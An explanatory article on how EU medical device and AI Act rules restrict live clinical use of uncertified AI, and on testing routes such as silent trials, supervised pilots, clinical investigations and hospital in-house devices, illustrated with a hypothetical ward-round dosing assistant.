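# EU limits on the live use of clinical AI, and pilot studies as a substitute

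## What do clinical AI, live deployment and controlled pilot mean?

Clinical AI means AI systems built to inform the diagnosis, treatment or monitoring of patients. Examples include programs that mark suspicious spots on an X-ray, scores that warn of a patient getting worse, and language models that read a patient's notes and propose a treatment. In the European Union, most of these systems are medical devices. They may enter routine care only with a CE marking, the manufacturer's mark that a product meets EU requirements. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body (an independent organisation designated for the task) must first assess the product. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) gives August 2028 as the date from which the duties for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will also apply to such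 devices.

When the law keeps a system out of routine care, developers and hospitals still test it on old records, in simulated ward rounds, in the background of a working ward, or with a few doctors under close supervision. How much can these tests show about whether the system would be safe in routine care?

In this hypothetical example, a general medical ward uses a language-model assistant. During the morning round it reads each patient's record (notes, laboratory results, drug chart) and suggests changes to medication. For a 78-year-old woman whose kidney function has dropped since admission, it suggests a lower dose of a blood thinner that the kidneys clear. The doctor can accept or ignore the suggestion, and the assistant cannot prescribe anything itself. It has no CE marking.

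### Clinical AI and administrative software

Whether a program is clinical AI depends on what kind of software it is and what it is for. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the AI Act's definitions, defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A language model clearly meets that definition. A calculator that multiplies body weight by a fixed dose per kilogram probably does not, although it may well be a medical device.

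Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software is a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Lawyers call this the intended purpose, and they look for it in the label, the instructions for use, the manufacturer's clinical evaluation and the advertising. A "for information only" label therefore does not settle whether software is a medical device if the manufacturer promises safer prescribing in its sales brochure.

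The main aid to applying this rule is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025). The group is made up of member-state representatives and chaired by the Commission, and its guidance does not bind the courts. Its examples of software that is not a medical device include hospital systems that handle admissions, appointments and billing, electronic health records that merely replace paper files, and general speech-to-text programs. Its examples of medical devices include a program that calculates a patient's chemotherapy dose and a module that analyses a patient's data to suggest dose adjustments or flag drug interactions in people with kidney impairment. The ward-round assistant matches the description of that module almost exactly.

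Search functions can fall on either side of the line. The group calls finding a record by its date or label "simple search", which stays outside the MDR. Search that uses natural language processing can fall under the MDR if it contributes to a medical purpose. An assistant that fetches the latest potassium result on request probably isn't clinical AI, but one that searches the notes for signs that support a diagnosis is.

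The group states that the risk of harm, even from a malfunction, is not a criterion for whether software is a medical device. A booking system that loses an urgent referral can badly hurt a patient, but it is still administrative software. Risk matters later, in deciding a device's class.

A single product can also combine parts that are medical devices with parts that are not. If the ward-round assistant also booked follow-up appointments, the manufacturer would have to identify which modules are medical devices. It would also have to check any non-medical parts that the medical ones depend on, such as the record-system screen that shows suggestions to the doctor. An update that adds dose suggestions to a record system may also add a medical device.

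Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, notes in *Software*, its page for manufacturers, that deciding whether software is administrative almost always needs a case-by-case assessment, and that the manufacturer is responsible for it. The manufacturer therefore assesses borderline cases first, although it has the most to gain from classifying the software as administrative.

### Live deployment

Live deployment means that a system is used in routine care and its output can influence what happens to a patient. A system that runs on current patients' data is not in live deployment if nobody treating them can see the output, even if its engineers speak of "live data". A six-week study in which two consultants see the system's suggestions is not live deployment either, because the suggestions can influence care but their use is not routine.

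EU law has a related term, "putting into service". Under the AI Act, it means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer (the organisation that uses the system under its own authority) for first use or for the developer's own use. Under the MDR, it is the stage at which a device, other than one under investigation, first reaches its final user ready for use. Both definitions describe a step in bringing a product to its users, whereas live deployment describes a situation on the ward. The two usually coincide, but a study can change treatment without putting anything into service in the legal sense. Safety then depends on the situation on the ward, not the legal category.

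The dividing line is influence on decisions, rather than accuracy or contact with real data. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that a system that changes decisions is intervening on the patient. Researchers therefore have to measure its effect as they would that of any other intervention, by asking what would have happened without it. Predictive accuracy does not measure this effect, which also depends on whether the doctor accepts the system's suggestions. The woman with failing kidneys gets a different dose if her doctor accepts a wrong suggestion, but nothing changes for her if the doctor ignores a correct one.

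Ethics committees have begun to make the same distinction. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage scheme from academic medical centres, in which review becomes stricter as the system gains influence on care. Work on old, de-identified records gets a light review, and running the system on current patients with its output hidden from clinicians gets a closer one. Once the output informs medical decisions, the convened board carries out a full review.

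### Controlled pilots

A controlled pilot is a limited test under set conditions, with chosen users, a fixed duration and safeguards, though the term covers very different studies.

In a simulated round, clinicians work through past or invented cases with the system as they would on a ward round or in a case conference, but none of their decisions affect a patient's care. For the ward-round assistant, three doctors and a pharmacist could spend an afternoon in a meeting room working through a dozen closed cases with it.

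In a silent trial, the system runs on the ward, on "prospective patients in real-time", while clinicians stay blind to its predictions (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022, *The silent trial*). The assistant would produce its suggestions every morning and save them to a file that nobody treating the patients can open. The method has no settled name. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists silent evaluation, shadow trial and shadow evaluation as synonyms. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 such studies published between 2015 and 2025. Their names and reporting varied widely, and there were no formal guidelines for running them, so two studies both called "shadow" may have used rather different methods.

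In a supervised live pilot, clinicians see the AI's output while treating real patients, with extra safeguards in place. Longo and colleagues ask for an easy way to override any recommendation, written criteria for switching the system off, and a procedure for reporting harm and near misses. On the imaginary ward, a pharmacist might also check each suggestion before anyone acts on it.

The AI Act uses the term "testing in real-world conditions" for temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The term is narrower than "controlled pilot" because it excludes simulated rounds.

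### Two meanings of "sandbox"

People who write about testing clinical AI use the word "sandbox" for two things that have little to do with each other.

Under the EU AI Act, a regulatory sandbox is a controlled framework, set up by a competent authority, in which a provider may develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system for a limited time under supervision. The provider and the authority agree a sandbox plan that sets the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods. The idea comes from financial technology, where strict rules made it hard for firms to try out new products. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the Commission brought it into EU AI law with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Freyer and colleagues point out that sandboxes are tied to single projects and are not a way to authorise a technology on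 a large scale.

A technical sandbox is an isolated computing environment where software can read copied records but cannot change real ones. A hospital's engineers can build one without permission from a medical device or AI regulator, though data protection law still applies to the copied records.

A study can use a technical sandbox without a regulatory one, or the reverse. If the hospital copies last year's records to an isolated server and runs the ward-round assistant on them, it is using only a technical sandbox. If the developer agrees a plan with the authority and, where the law allows it, two consultants then use the assistant on a working ward, the study is in a regulatory sandbox but the software is used in real care. Some regulatory sandboxes offer only legal advice, so no software has to run.

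The word "sandbox" is used even more loosely in health care. Elvidge, Crabb and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing a sandbox approach in health technology assessment*, note that it has no agreed definition. They report thirteen health-care sandboxes from an earlier review, some of them isolated testing spaces and others regulatory. Their own sandbox was a series of reviews, surveys and online workshops with a pool of 120 experts, and it tested no product. So a system that "was tested in a sandbox" may not have been tested with patients, and a regulator may never have looked at it.

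### The order of evidence

Researchers usually build up evidence about clinical AI in steps, from those that cannot touch a patient to those that can.

| Step | Are the patients real? | Do clinicians see the output? | Can care change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on past data | Yes, but their treatment is over | No | No |
| Simulated round | Past or invented cases | Yes | No |
| Silent trial | Yes, under treatment now | No, not those who treat them | No |
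| Supervised live pilot | Yes | Yes, a chosen few | Yes, under extra safeguards |
| Randomised trial | Yes | Yes, in the group with AI | Yes, in the group with AI |
| Monitored routine use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The order is a convention, and authors vary it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), on systems that help choose drugs for an irregular heartbeat, has six stages. The first two use past data, the second with patients from other places and periods. They are followed by a silent trial, an early clinical study, a randomised comparison with ordinary guideline-based prescribing, and surveillance. *Artificial Intelligence for Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prevention in Cardiac Surgery* (2026) puts tests of how staff cope with the alerts after the silent trial. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure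 FHIR pipelines* (2026), on the secure exchange of health records, starts with synthetic records, then moves to simulations with users and a small pilot, with no separate silent stage. A simulated round costs little and needs no connection to the live record system, so it is often sensible to hold one early, and a team can hold another after the silent trial.

Each step exists because the one before it can mislead. Tests on past data are the easiest to run but also the easiest to misread, because old records contain the right answer only for some patients. Joshi and colleagues describe a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. Diagnosing the disease takes an ultrasound scan of the heart, so the model can be checked only on patients whose doctors ordered the scan. The disease occurs at a different rate among all patients who have an electrocardiogram,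 so a different share of the model's alarms would be correct if it were used on all of them. The ward-round assistant would have a similar problem. Last year's charts show which doses the doctors changed, but they are much less informative about doses that should have been changed and weren't.

A silent trial removes some of this difficulty because it tests the system on the patients it would be used for. The kidney model that Kwong and colleagues tested had done well on past data but did no better than chance in its first silent trial, until they found and corrected the causes.

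In the simulated round, doctors react to the assistant's suggestions, but on closed cases, with time to think and nothing at stake. The silent trial uses current patients on the ward, but the doctors do not know what the assistant suggested. The supervised live pilot is the first step in which a doctor sees the suggestion while deciding about a patient under treatment. That is the situation in which a wrong dose would cause harm, and the one that the law restricts for an uncertified system.

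Live pilots have their own reporting standard, DECIDE-AI, which 151 experts helped to draw up. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2022), a review of such standards, DECIDE-AI focuses on clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Preparing for a larger trial is roughly what a small live study can achieve. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026), surgical AI needs stronger evidence the closer its output comes to an irreversible act, and better technical performance may not mean fewer injuries. A medication suggestion is easier to reverse than a surgeon's cut because a doctor can change it the next morning, though with a blood thinner that is sometimes too late.

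## Which EU rules apply before clinical AI enters routine care?

In December 2026, the MDR bars the ward-round assistant from routine care because the assistant lacks CE marking. The regulation has applied since May 2021 and requires this marking outside studies and a few exemptions. The AI Act will add a second set of duties later. Writers on clinical AI often conflate the two laws.

MDCG 2025-6 (2025) is the main official guide to how these rules fit together. The Medical Device Coordination Group published this set of questions and answers jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Board, the AI Act's panel of member-state representatives. Like the group's other guidance, it is not binding, and the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act have made some of its dates obsolete.

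### Intended purpose and Rule 11

A manufacturer first states what the software is for, which patients it covers and who will use it. This statement of intended purpose determines whether the software is a medical device and, if so, its risk class. The MDR has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing scrutiny.

For software the class usually comes from Rule 11 in the MDR's Annex VIII:

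- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors physiological processes also falls into IIa, or into IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
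- All other software falls into class I.

Little clinical AI fits the last line, because nearly every system that informs a patient's diagnosis, treatment or monitoring meets one of the first two. MDCG puts most medical AI in class IIa or above. When it revised its software guidance in June 2025, it added one new class I example, an app that turns symbols chosen by the user into speech. The newsletter OpenRegulatory complained in *MDCG 2019-11 (Class I), 2025-6 (AI Act), Free Q&A* that the example resembles none of the fifty-odd medical apps that had come out since the previous version.

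The ward-round assistant suggests doses that doctors use to decide on treatment, so it is at least class IIa. This holds even though the doctor makes the final decision, because Rule 11 covers information that people use to decide. Whether the assistant belongs in a higher class is less clear. Taken literally, "could cause death" describes many treatment decisions, and an overdose of a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. That reading would put the assistant in class III.

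The coordination group interprets the rule less strictly in its software guidance, which bases the class on how ill the patient is and how directly the information steers care. A program that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor is in class IIa, while one that analyses brain scans to guide treatment in acute stroke is in class III. An assistant that proposes doses on a general ward falls between the two, most likely in class IIb. The manufacturer proposes a class, the notified body can dispute it, and a national authority decides if they cannot agree. No reasonable reading puts the assistant in class I, so it needs a notified body in any case.

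### What certification involves

Before going to the notified body, the manufacturer needs a quality management system (written procedures for design, testing, complaints and updates), a technical file, and a clinical evaluation showing that the device is safe and does what the manufacturer promises. For software, the coordination group's guidance divides the clinical evaluation into three parts.

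The first is whether the kind of output has an accepted link to the patient's condition. The assistant meets this easily, because doctors have long lowered the dose of certain blood thinners when the kidneys fail. The second is whether the software handles its input correctly, for example by picking out the latest kidney value and not last month's. The third is whether its output is clinically useful and correct for the patients it is meant for. A language model can do well on the first two and still fail the third, because real notes contain contradictions, abbreviations and doses changed by telephone.

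The clinical data have to represent the patients and setting that the manufacturer names. MDCG lists age, sex, ethnicity, place, medical condition, the environment of use and the way measurements reach the system. A manufacturer that tested the assistant only at one university hospital would have trouble claiming a purpose that covers small rural wards with a different record system.

Manufacturers can sometimes complete a clinical evaluation without a new study on patients, by using published literature, data about an equivalent device or tests with past records. Class III devices require a clinical investigation by default, with exceptions. Manufacturers of higher-class devices therefore depend more on evidence that they can gather only by trying the system on patients before certification. The law provides separate routes for this testing.

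The notified body audits the quality management system, carries out inspections and reviews technical documentation, though not necessarily for every product. According to MDCG, before issuing a certificate it must assess at least one representative device per generic device group in class IIb and a sample for each category of devices in class IIa. Class III devices are reviewed individually. If the assistant were placed in class IIa and its manufacturer already sold similar software, the notified body might certify the range without reviewing the assistant's own documentation.

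After the notified body issues its certificate, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. The certificate lasts up to five years, during which the notified body carries out regular audits and the manufacturer has to collect data on how the device performs in use. A hospital that buys the product knows that the notified body has independently checked the manufacturer's procedures and at least a sample of its evidence, but it cannot conclude from this that patients did better with the software than without it.

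### Two routes into the AI Act's high-risk category

The AI Act has its own category, the high-risk AI system, and a clinical system can enter it by two routes.

The first route to high-risk status is Article 6(1) of the AI Act, which sets two conditions. The AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, which include the MDR. That product must also need a conformity assessment by a third party, which for medical devices is a notified body. According to MDCG's table of device classes, devices in classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk, as are the few class I devices that need a notified body because they are sterile, measure something or are reusable surgical instruments. Other class I devices are not high-risk under this rule, and neither are devices that a hospital makes and uses itself under the MDR's in-house exemption,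 which has its own conditions.

The AI Act's label "high-risk" is misleading because it covers ordinary class IIa software, near the bottom of the MDR's scale, as well as class III software for acute stroke. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the AI Act builds on the risk class set by product law, so a high-risk label under the Act does not move a device into a higher MDR class. In *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the lawyer Lölfing calls the AI Act a second layer on top of the device rules and puts the high-risk threshold at roughly class IIa.

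The definition of a safety component matters when the AI is one part of a larger device. As amended in July 2026, it covers any component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, or whose failure would endanger people. In an infusion pump, a module that predicts when the battery will fail is a safety component, since a pump that stops without warning can harm the patient. A module that dims the screen at night to suit the user is not, provided that staff can still read the alarms. The amendment excludes AI used only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance, but restores the high-risk label if failure would endanger health. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the category by calling a dosing function "user assistance".

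The second route is Article 6(2) of the European Union's AI Act (2024), which treats the uses listed in Annex III as high-risk whatever the product. The list includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending out ambulances, or triage patients in emergency care. Software can be on this list without being a medical device, so a hospital buying a tool to rank emergency calls has to check both lists. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but it then has to document its reasoning and register the system.

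Another entry on the list covers public authorities' decisions about who may have health care. In the European Commission's breast screening example, a system that decides whether a woman is eligible for a mammogram while drafting her invitation is high-risk under this entry, but one that only identifies people who need preventive care is not. A third entry, on biometrics, could cover more clinical software. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the Commission's draft counts systems that infer a patient's health status from gait, an electrocardiogram or an electroencephalogram as biometric categorisation. If the final guidelines keep that reading, much ordinary cardiology and neurology software will fall under both routes.

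The table shows how both laws apply to the assistant and to variants of it that have a different stated purpose but might have nearly the same code.

| Stated purpose | MDR class | Notified body? | AI Act high-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the latest laboratory results on request | Not a device | No | No |
| Books follow-up appointments | Not a device | No | No |
| Suggests changes to medication | At least IIa, probably IIb | Yes | Yes, through Annex I |
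| Warns that a patient's vital signs show immediate danger | IIb | Yes | Yes, through Annex I |
| Ranks patients in the emergency department by urgency | At least IIa | Yes | Yes, through Annex I and Annex III |

When both routes apply to a system, as in the last row, the manufacturer follows the MDR's certification procedure. The MDCG took that view in 2025, and the 2026 amendments made it law.

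### Duties for manufacturers

The AI Act calls the manufacturer a "provider" and places most of the duties for high-risk systems on it. Many of these duties resemble those in the MDR, including risk management, technical documentation, a quality management system, and monitoring after sale. The manufacturer may add the new requirements to the procedures and technical file it already keeps for the MDR.

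MDCG explains that the MDR covers the risks of software in general but does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The AI Act adds some duties and makes others much more specific. The data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the manufacturer must look for and correct biases in them. The system must record events automatically over its lifetime. The manufacturer must test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and must protect it against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with the training data. Monitoring after sale must also cover, where relevant, how the system interacts with other AI systems.

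Several of these are hard to apply to an assistant built on a language model, because its manufacturer probably did not train the model and may never have seen the training data. The AI Act therefore requires the model's supplier and the provider of the high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, added fines for breaching this duty. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source components but not suppliers of general-purpose models, even open ones.

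A hospital could also turn a general chatbot into a high-risk system by instructing it to suggest doses, and the hospital would then become the provider. The original developer would have to help with documentation and access unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, which it can do with a sentence in its terms of use.

### Human oversight and the duties of hospitals

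The manufacturer and the hospital share responsibility for human oversight. Under Article 14, the manufacturer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The article explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The manufacturer must also build in operating limits that the system cannot override.

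More human control is not always safer. MDCG gives the example of a robot carrying out a critical step of an operation largely on its own, where a design that lets someone interrupt could endanger the patient. The manufacturer has to work out where intervention helps and where it harms. With the ward-round assistant, a doctor can ignore a suggestion at any time, but oversight depends entirely on the doctor noticing that a dose is wrong, perhaps on the twentieth patient of the morning. The manufacturer can meet the design requirement in full and still need tests with doctors to learn how often they will notice on a real round.

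The hospital, as the deployer, has lighter duties, mostly in Article 26:

- It uses the system according to the instructions.
- It assigns oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it.
- It makes sure that the input data it controls suit the system's purpose.
- It monitors how the system works, tells the manufacturer about risks, and stops using the system if it appears dangerous.
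- It keeps the system's logs for at least six months.
- It informs staff before it introduces the system at their workplace.

A hospital that uses an Annex III system must also tell patients that the system is helping to make decisions about them. A public hospital, or a private one that provides a public service, must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Both duties would apply to an emergency department with a triage system, but not to the general ward with its assistant, because the assistant is high-risk only through Annex I.

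In the second item, authority is the hardest requirement to meet. A junior doctor who must justify every rejected suggestion to a consultant may have the training but hardly the authority. The law leaves it to the hospital to ensure that staff have this authority, and the notified body assesses the manufacturer without inspecting the ward.

### The dates, and systems already on the market

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The original AI Act set August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for those under Annex I. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The reasons given in its preamble are that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The Commission had first proposed a conditional trigger, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, but the legislators preferred fixed dates that people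 could plan for.

An emergency triage device is high-risk under both Annex III, which points to December 2027, and Annex I, which points to August 2028. For devices covered by both annexes, the regulation settles which certification procedure applies but does not expressly specify which date counts. MDCG wrote in 2025 that Annex I alone should prevail where both apply, but it was answering a question about procedures. Validaitor, an AI compliance vendor, lists emergency triage under the earlier date. A manufacturer of such a device would be wise to prepare for 2027.

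The high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The coordination group had read the original text as applying to each unit, so every copy sold after that date would have had to comply. The preamble to the 2026 amendment applies the rule to the type and model instead. If the assistant gets its CE marking in March 2028 and one hospital starts using it in May, the manufacturer may keep selling the same version to other hospitals in 2029 with no high-risk duties under the AI Act. The MDR still applies to every copy.

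The grace period helps most when a product's design stays the same. An algorithm that measures bones on an X-ray can go years without a redesign. A language-model assistant would probably need changes sooner, because developers often replace the underlying models and withdraw old ones. Switching to a new model seems very likely to count as a significant change in design, and the manufacturer would then have to comply in full, including a new conformity assessment. The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to delay updates, which may be bad for patients when treatment guidelines change.

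Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply with the AI Act by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The Act does not define "public authority", and many European hospitals are public. If courts or regulators decide that municipal hospitals are public authorities, the grace period for much of the hospital market will end two years after it begins.

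### Limiting the double burden

Device makers wanted more than a postponement. Taylor Wessing reports that industry associations, including MedTech Europe, lobbied for a single procedure under the device rules, and that the European Parliament proposed moving the MDR to the part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The final compromise left the MDR where it was. It did move the machinery law, and the Commission will write the AI requirements into that law itself. A pending reform of the MDR would do something similar for medical devices.

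Device makers got a narrower concession. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt acts that limit particular AI Act duties for products whose sector law already gives equal or better protection, provided overall protection does not fall. The Parliament or the Council can block such an act within three months. Until one is in force, manufacturers have to plan to comply fully with both the AI Act and device law.

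How much this will save them is uncertain. Risk management and quality management look like the best candidates for lighter rules, since the MDR already covers them in detail. The rules on training data and automatic logs look like poor candidates, because they fill gaps in the device law. The Commission's power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it cannot lighten the hospital's duties, which begin at Article 26.

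Notified bodies designated under the MDR may also check the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment, if their designation covered certain points of independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A manufacturer should then need only one notified body and one file. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on combining the two sets of procedures by August 2027. If few notified bodies have qualified by the summer of 2028, manufacturers may have to wait for one.

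### What the rules bar in 2026

Some parts of the AI Act already apply. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, as did a duty to train staff who use AI. The July amendment softened that duty, which now requires supporting staff's AI literacy without guaranteeing any particular level. Since August 2026, patients must be able to tell when they are talking to a chatbot. None of these rules stops a hospital from using a dose-suggestion system.

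Studies that name the AI Act as the current bar to live use are therefore imprecise. The relevant high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028, and they will be conditions that a product must meet, not a prohibition. Even without the AI Act, the ward-round assistant would still need CE marking under the MDR. The mistake is understandable, since until July 2026 the official timetable had the first high-risk duties starting that August. But a team that believes the AI Act is the obstacle may wait for the wrong date, or assume that its system is lawful in the meantime because the duties were postponed.

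The MDR allows certified AI in routine care, and such software is in use across the EU, most visibly in radiology. CE-marked software highlights suspected fractures, bleeds and lung nodules on scans, and some breast-screening programmes use it to help read mammograms. Some older software still relies on a CE marking from before the MDR. Its makers often certified it themselves, because the old rules put most software in the lowest class. Transitional rules let them keep selling it until the end of 2028 if they applied for MDR certification in time and do not change it significantly.

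The MDR also does not stop a doctor from asking a general-purpose chatbot a question, because a chatbot whose developer does not intend it for medical use is not a medical device. Data protection law, the hospital's own policy and the doctor's professional duties may all forbid pasting in a patient's notes. As a result, a doctor may be able to get a dose suggestion from a general chatbot that nobody has tested for the purpose, while an assistant built and partly tested for that task has to wait for its certificate.

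## How can an uncertified system lawfully be tested?

The manufacturer of the ward-round assistant may test it on patients before it has a certificate. The MDR allows studies of uncertified devices under set conditions, and it also lets hospitals use devices they have built for themselves. The AI Act does not apply to most research before market entry, but it has its own procedure for testing outside the laboratory. The rules a team must follow depend mainly on who built the system and whether anyone treating a patient can see its output.

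### Clinical investigations

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the MDR, defines a clinical investigation as a systematic study that involves at least one human subject and assesses the safety or performance of a device. If two consultants use the assistant for six weeks while a researcher counts its wrong suggestions, that is a clinical investigation, even if the hospital calls it a pilot or a quality project.

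The main guide to these studies is MDCG's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2023), a set of fifty questions and answers. It distinguishes studies of a device from studies that only use one. A drug trial in which nurses measure blood pressure does not investigate the blood-pressure monitor, but the monitor must be lawfully on the market. A manufacturer therefore cannot bring the uncertified assistant onto a ward as a tool in someone else's drug trial. If the trial also measured how well the assistant performed, it would become a clinical investigation of the assistant.

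How much of the MDR applies depends on the study's purpose. Articles 62 to 81 apply in full when the manufacturer wants the results for certification. They also apply when someone tests a certified device outside its intended purpose, for example when a hospital tries using certified kidney-dosing software for antibiotics the manufacturer did not list.

The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for starting, managing and financing the study, applies to the device authority in each country where the study will run. The application includes a clinical investigation plan, a brochure for the doctors on what is known about the device, the consent forms, and proof of cover for any injury. The sponsor must also declare that the device already meets the MDR's general safety requirements in every respect except those under study. For the assistant, the sponsor must therefore finish the risk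 analysis, software tests and security work first, leaving open only how good its suggestions are on a real ward.

The authority has ten days to check whether the application is complete, and longer if documents are missing. For a non-invasive device in class IIa or IIb, the sponsor may begin as soon as the authority has accepted the file, unless national law requires explicit authorisation or an ethics committee has objected. For a class III device, the sponsor must wait for authorisation, and the authority has 45 days to decide, or 65 if it consults experts. Software that only reads records is non-invasive, so the assistant's study could start weeks earlier if the assistant is in class IIb rather than class III.

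For every device class, a negative opinion from the ethics committee can block the study. MDCG notes that the MDR does not specify the details of ethics review, so procedures may differ between countries, and a sponsor has to look up the one in each country where the study will run.

Each patient must give written consent after talking with a qualified member of the team and having enough time to decide, and may withdraw at any point without giving a reason. This is difficult on a ward round because the team has to ask before the round starts, and some patients on a general medical ward are too confused to consent. A legal representative can consent for them only under strict conditions, including that researchers could not get comparable data from people able to decide for themselves. The assistant's sponsor would struggle to meet that condition, so the study would probably leave out many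 confused patients, who often take several drugs and are easily harmed by a wrong dose.

When a sudden, serious condition leaves no time to ask for consent, the MDR lets a team include the patient first and ask afterwards. A developer of emergency triage software might be able to use this exception. It would rarely help with the ward-round assistant, whose patients are already admitted and can usually wait an hour.

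The MDR sets no maximum length for a clinical investigation, so the investigation plan sets the duration. The sponsor must report without delay any serious adverse event that may be linked to the device. Whatever the result, it must submit a report within a year of the end of the study, or within three months if the study stopped early.

Changes during the study are a particular problem for language models. The sponsor must notify the authority of any change that could substantially affect patients' safety or the reliability of the data, then wait 38 days, during which the authority can refuse. Replacing the assistant's underlying model with a newer one would very likely count as such a change. A manufacturer that normally updates its software every two weeks would have to freeze it for the study or plan the study in stages. NAMSA's *MDCG 2021-6 Rev 1*, a summary by a firm that runs device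 studies, notes that a sponsor can combine the pilot and main stages in one investigation. The assistant's sponsor could therefore begin with two consultants and extend the study to whole wards under the same plan.

### Studies not aimed at certification

A university team may want to know whether doctors accept the assistant's suggestions, without any plan to sell it. This is still a clinical investigation, but Article 82 applies only part of the MDR's rules to it. According to Advisera's *Requirements regarding other clinical investigations*, which reprints the article, the rules that remain are these:

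- The study needs scientific and ethical review, and no ethics committee may have given a negative opinion.
- The sponsor, or a legal representative, must be established in the EU.
- Subjects must give informed consent, and vulnerable people must have appropriate protection.
- The team must safeguard subjects' physical and mental integrity, their privacy and their data.
- The device must meet the general safety requirements apart from the aspects under study.
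- The investigator must have a recognised professional qualification.

Article 82 does not require authorisation from the device authority. It also omits the explicit condition that expected benefits must justify the foreseeable risks, although an ethics committee will normally weigh the two anyway. Each member state may add its own requirements, and MDCG tells sponsors to check for them. The same small study may therefore need only an ethics opinion in one country but an application to the device authority in another.

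A hospital team that runs its study under the lighter rules of Article 82 and later founds a company to sell the assistant will have data that it did not collect for certification. A notified body may accept some of the data as supporting evidence, but it could also ask for a new investigation under Article 62. Teams that might sell a system would do better to follow the stricter rules from the start.

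### Systems that a hospital builds for itself

Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself from nearly all of the regulation, including CE marking. The general safety requirements still apply. The hospital must also meet several conditions:

- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
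- It justifies in writing that no equivalent device on the market meets the needs of its patients at the appropriate level of performance.
- It documents the design, the intended purpose and the performance data in enough detail for the authority to check them.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and states any safety requirements not fully met.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects faults.

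The exemption does not cover manufacture on an industrial scale, a term that the MDR does not define. The limit is hard to apply to software, because a hospital can install a program on forty wards as easily as on one. The ban on transfer is clearer. If two hospitals in the same group are separate legal entities, one cannot give its assistant to the other.

No authority approves the device in advance. The national authority can demand the justification, inspect the hospital and restrict the use of a type of device, and the hospital must answer its questions. Patients do not give research consent, because the hospital is treating them, not studying them. There is no fixed time limit, but the justification must remain true. If a company later certifies an equivalent product, the hospital will probably have to buy it or explain why that product does not suit its patients.

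This exemption is the only route in this section that permits live deployment of software that no outside body has assessed. It depends on the hospital's own engineering and quality staff, and few hospitals have enough such staff to build and maintain a system that reads whole patient records.

Such work is often still at an early stage, as a German project shows. In *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation*, Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues describe three AI tools that developers built in a hospital setting with money from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. One drafts discharge letters from the record. Another is a voice assistant that patients can ask at the bedside about their medication schedule or calendar. The third combines nursing assessments with a language model's analysis of the progress notes to find patients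 at risk of falls, pressure ulcers or malnutrition.

The tools differ in how much they need the exemption. The voice assistant gives no direct medical advice, and the letter-writing tool is meant to save doctors time, so their developers could, depending on the details, argue that neither is a medical device. The nursing-risk tool predicts harm to individual patients, so it is almost certainly a medical device. Its developers would have to show, among other things, that no certified product on the market does the same job well enough.

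None of the three has reached patients. The funding covered only research and development and expressly excluded clinical testing. For the nursing tool, Schönfelder and colleagues suggest a controlled trial comparing falls, pressure ulcers and malnutrition on wards with and without the software. Article 5(5) does not require such a trial, so a hospital could lawfully start using the tool with much weaker evidence. Under the general safety requirements, a device must achieve its intended performance and its benefits must outweigh its risks, but the hospital judges this for itself.

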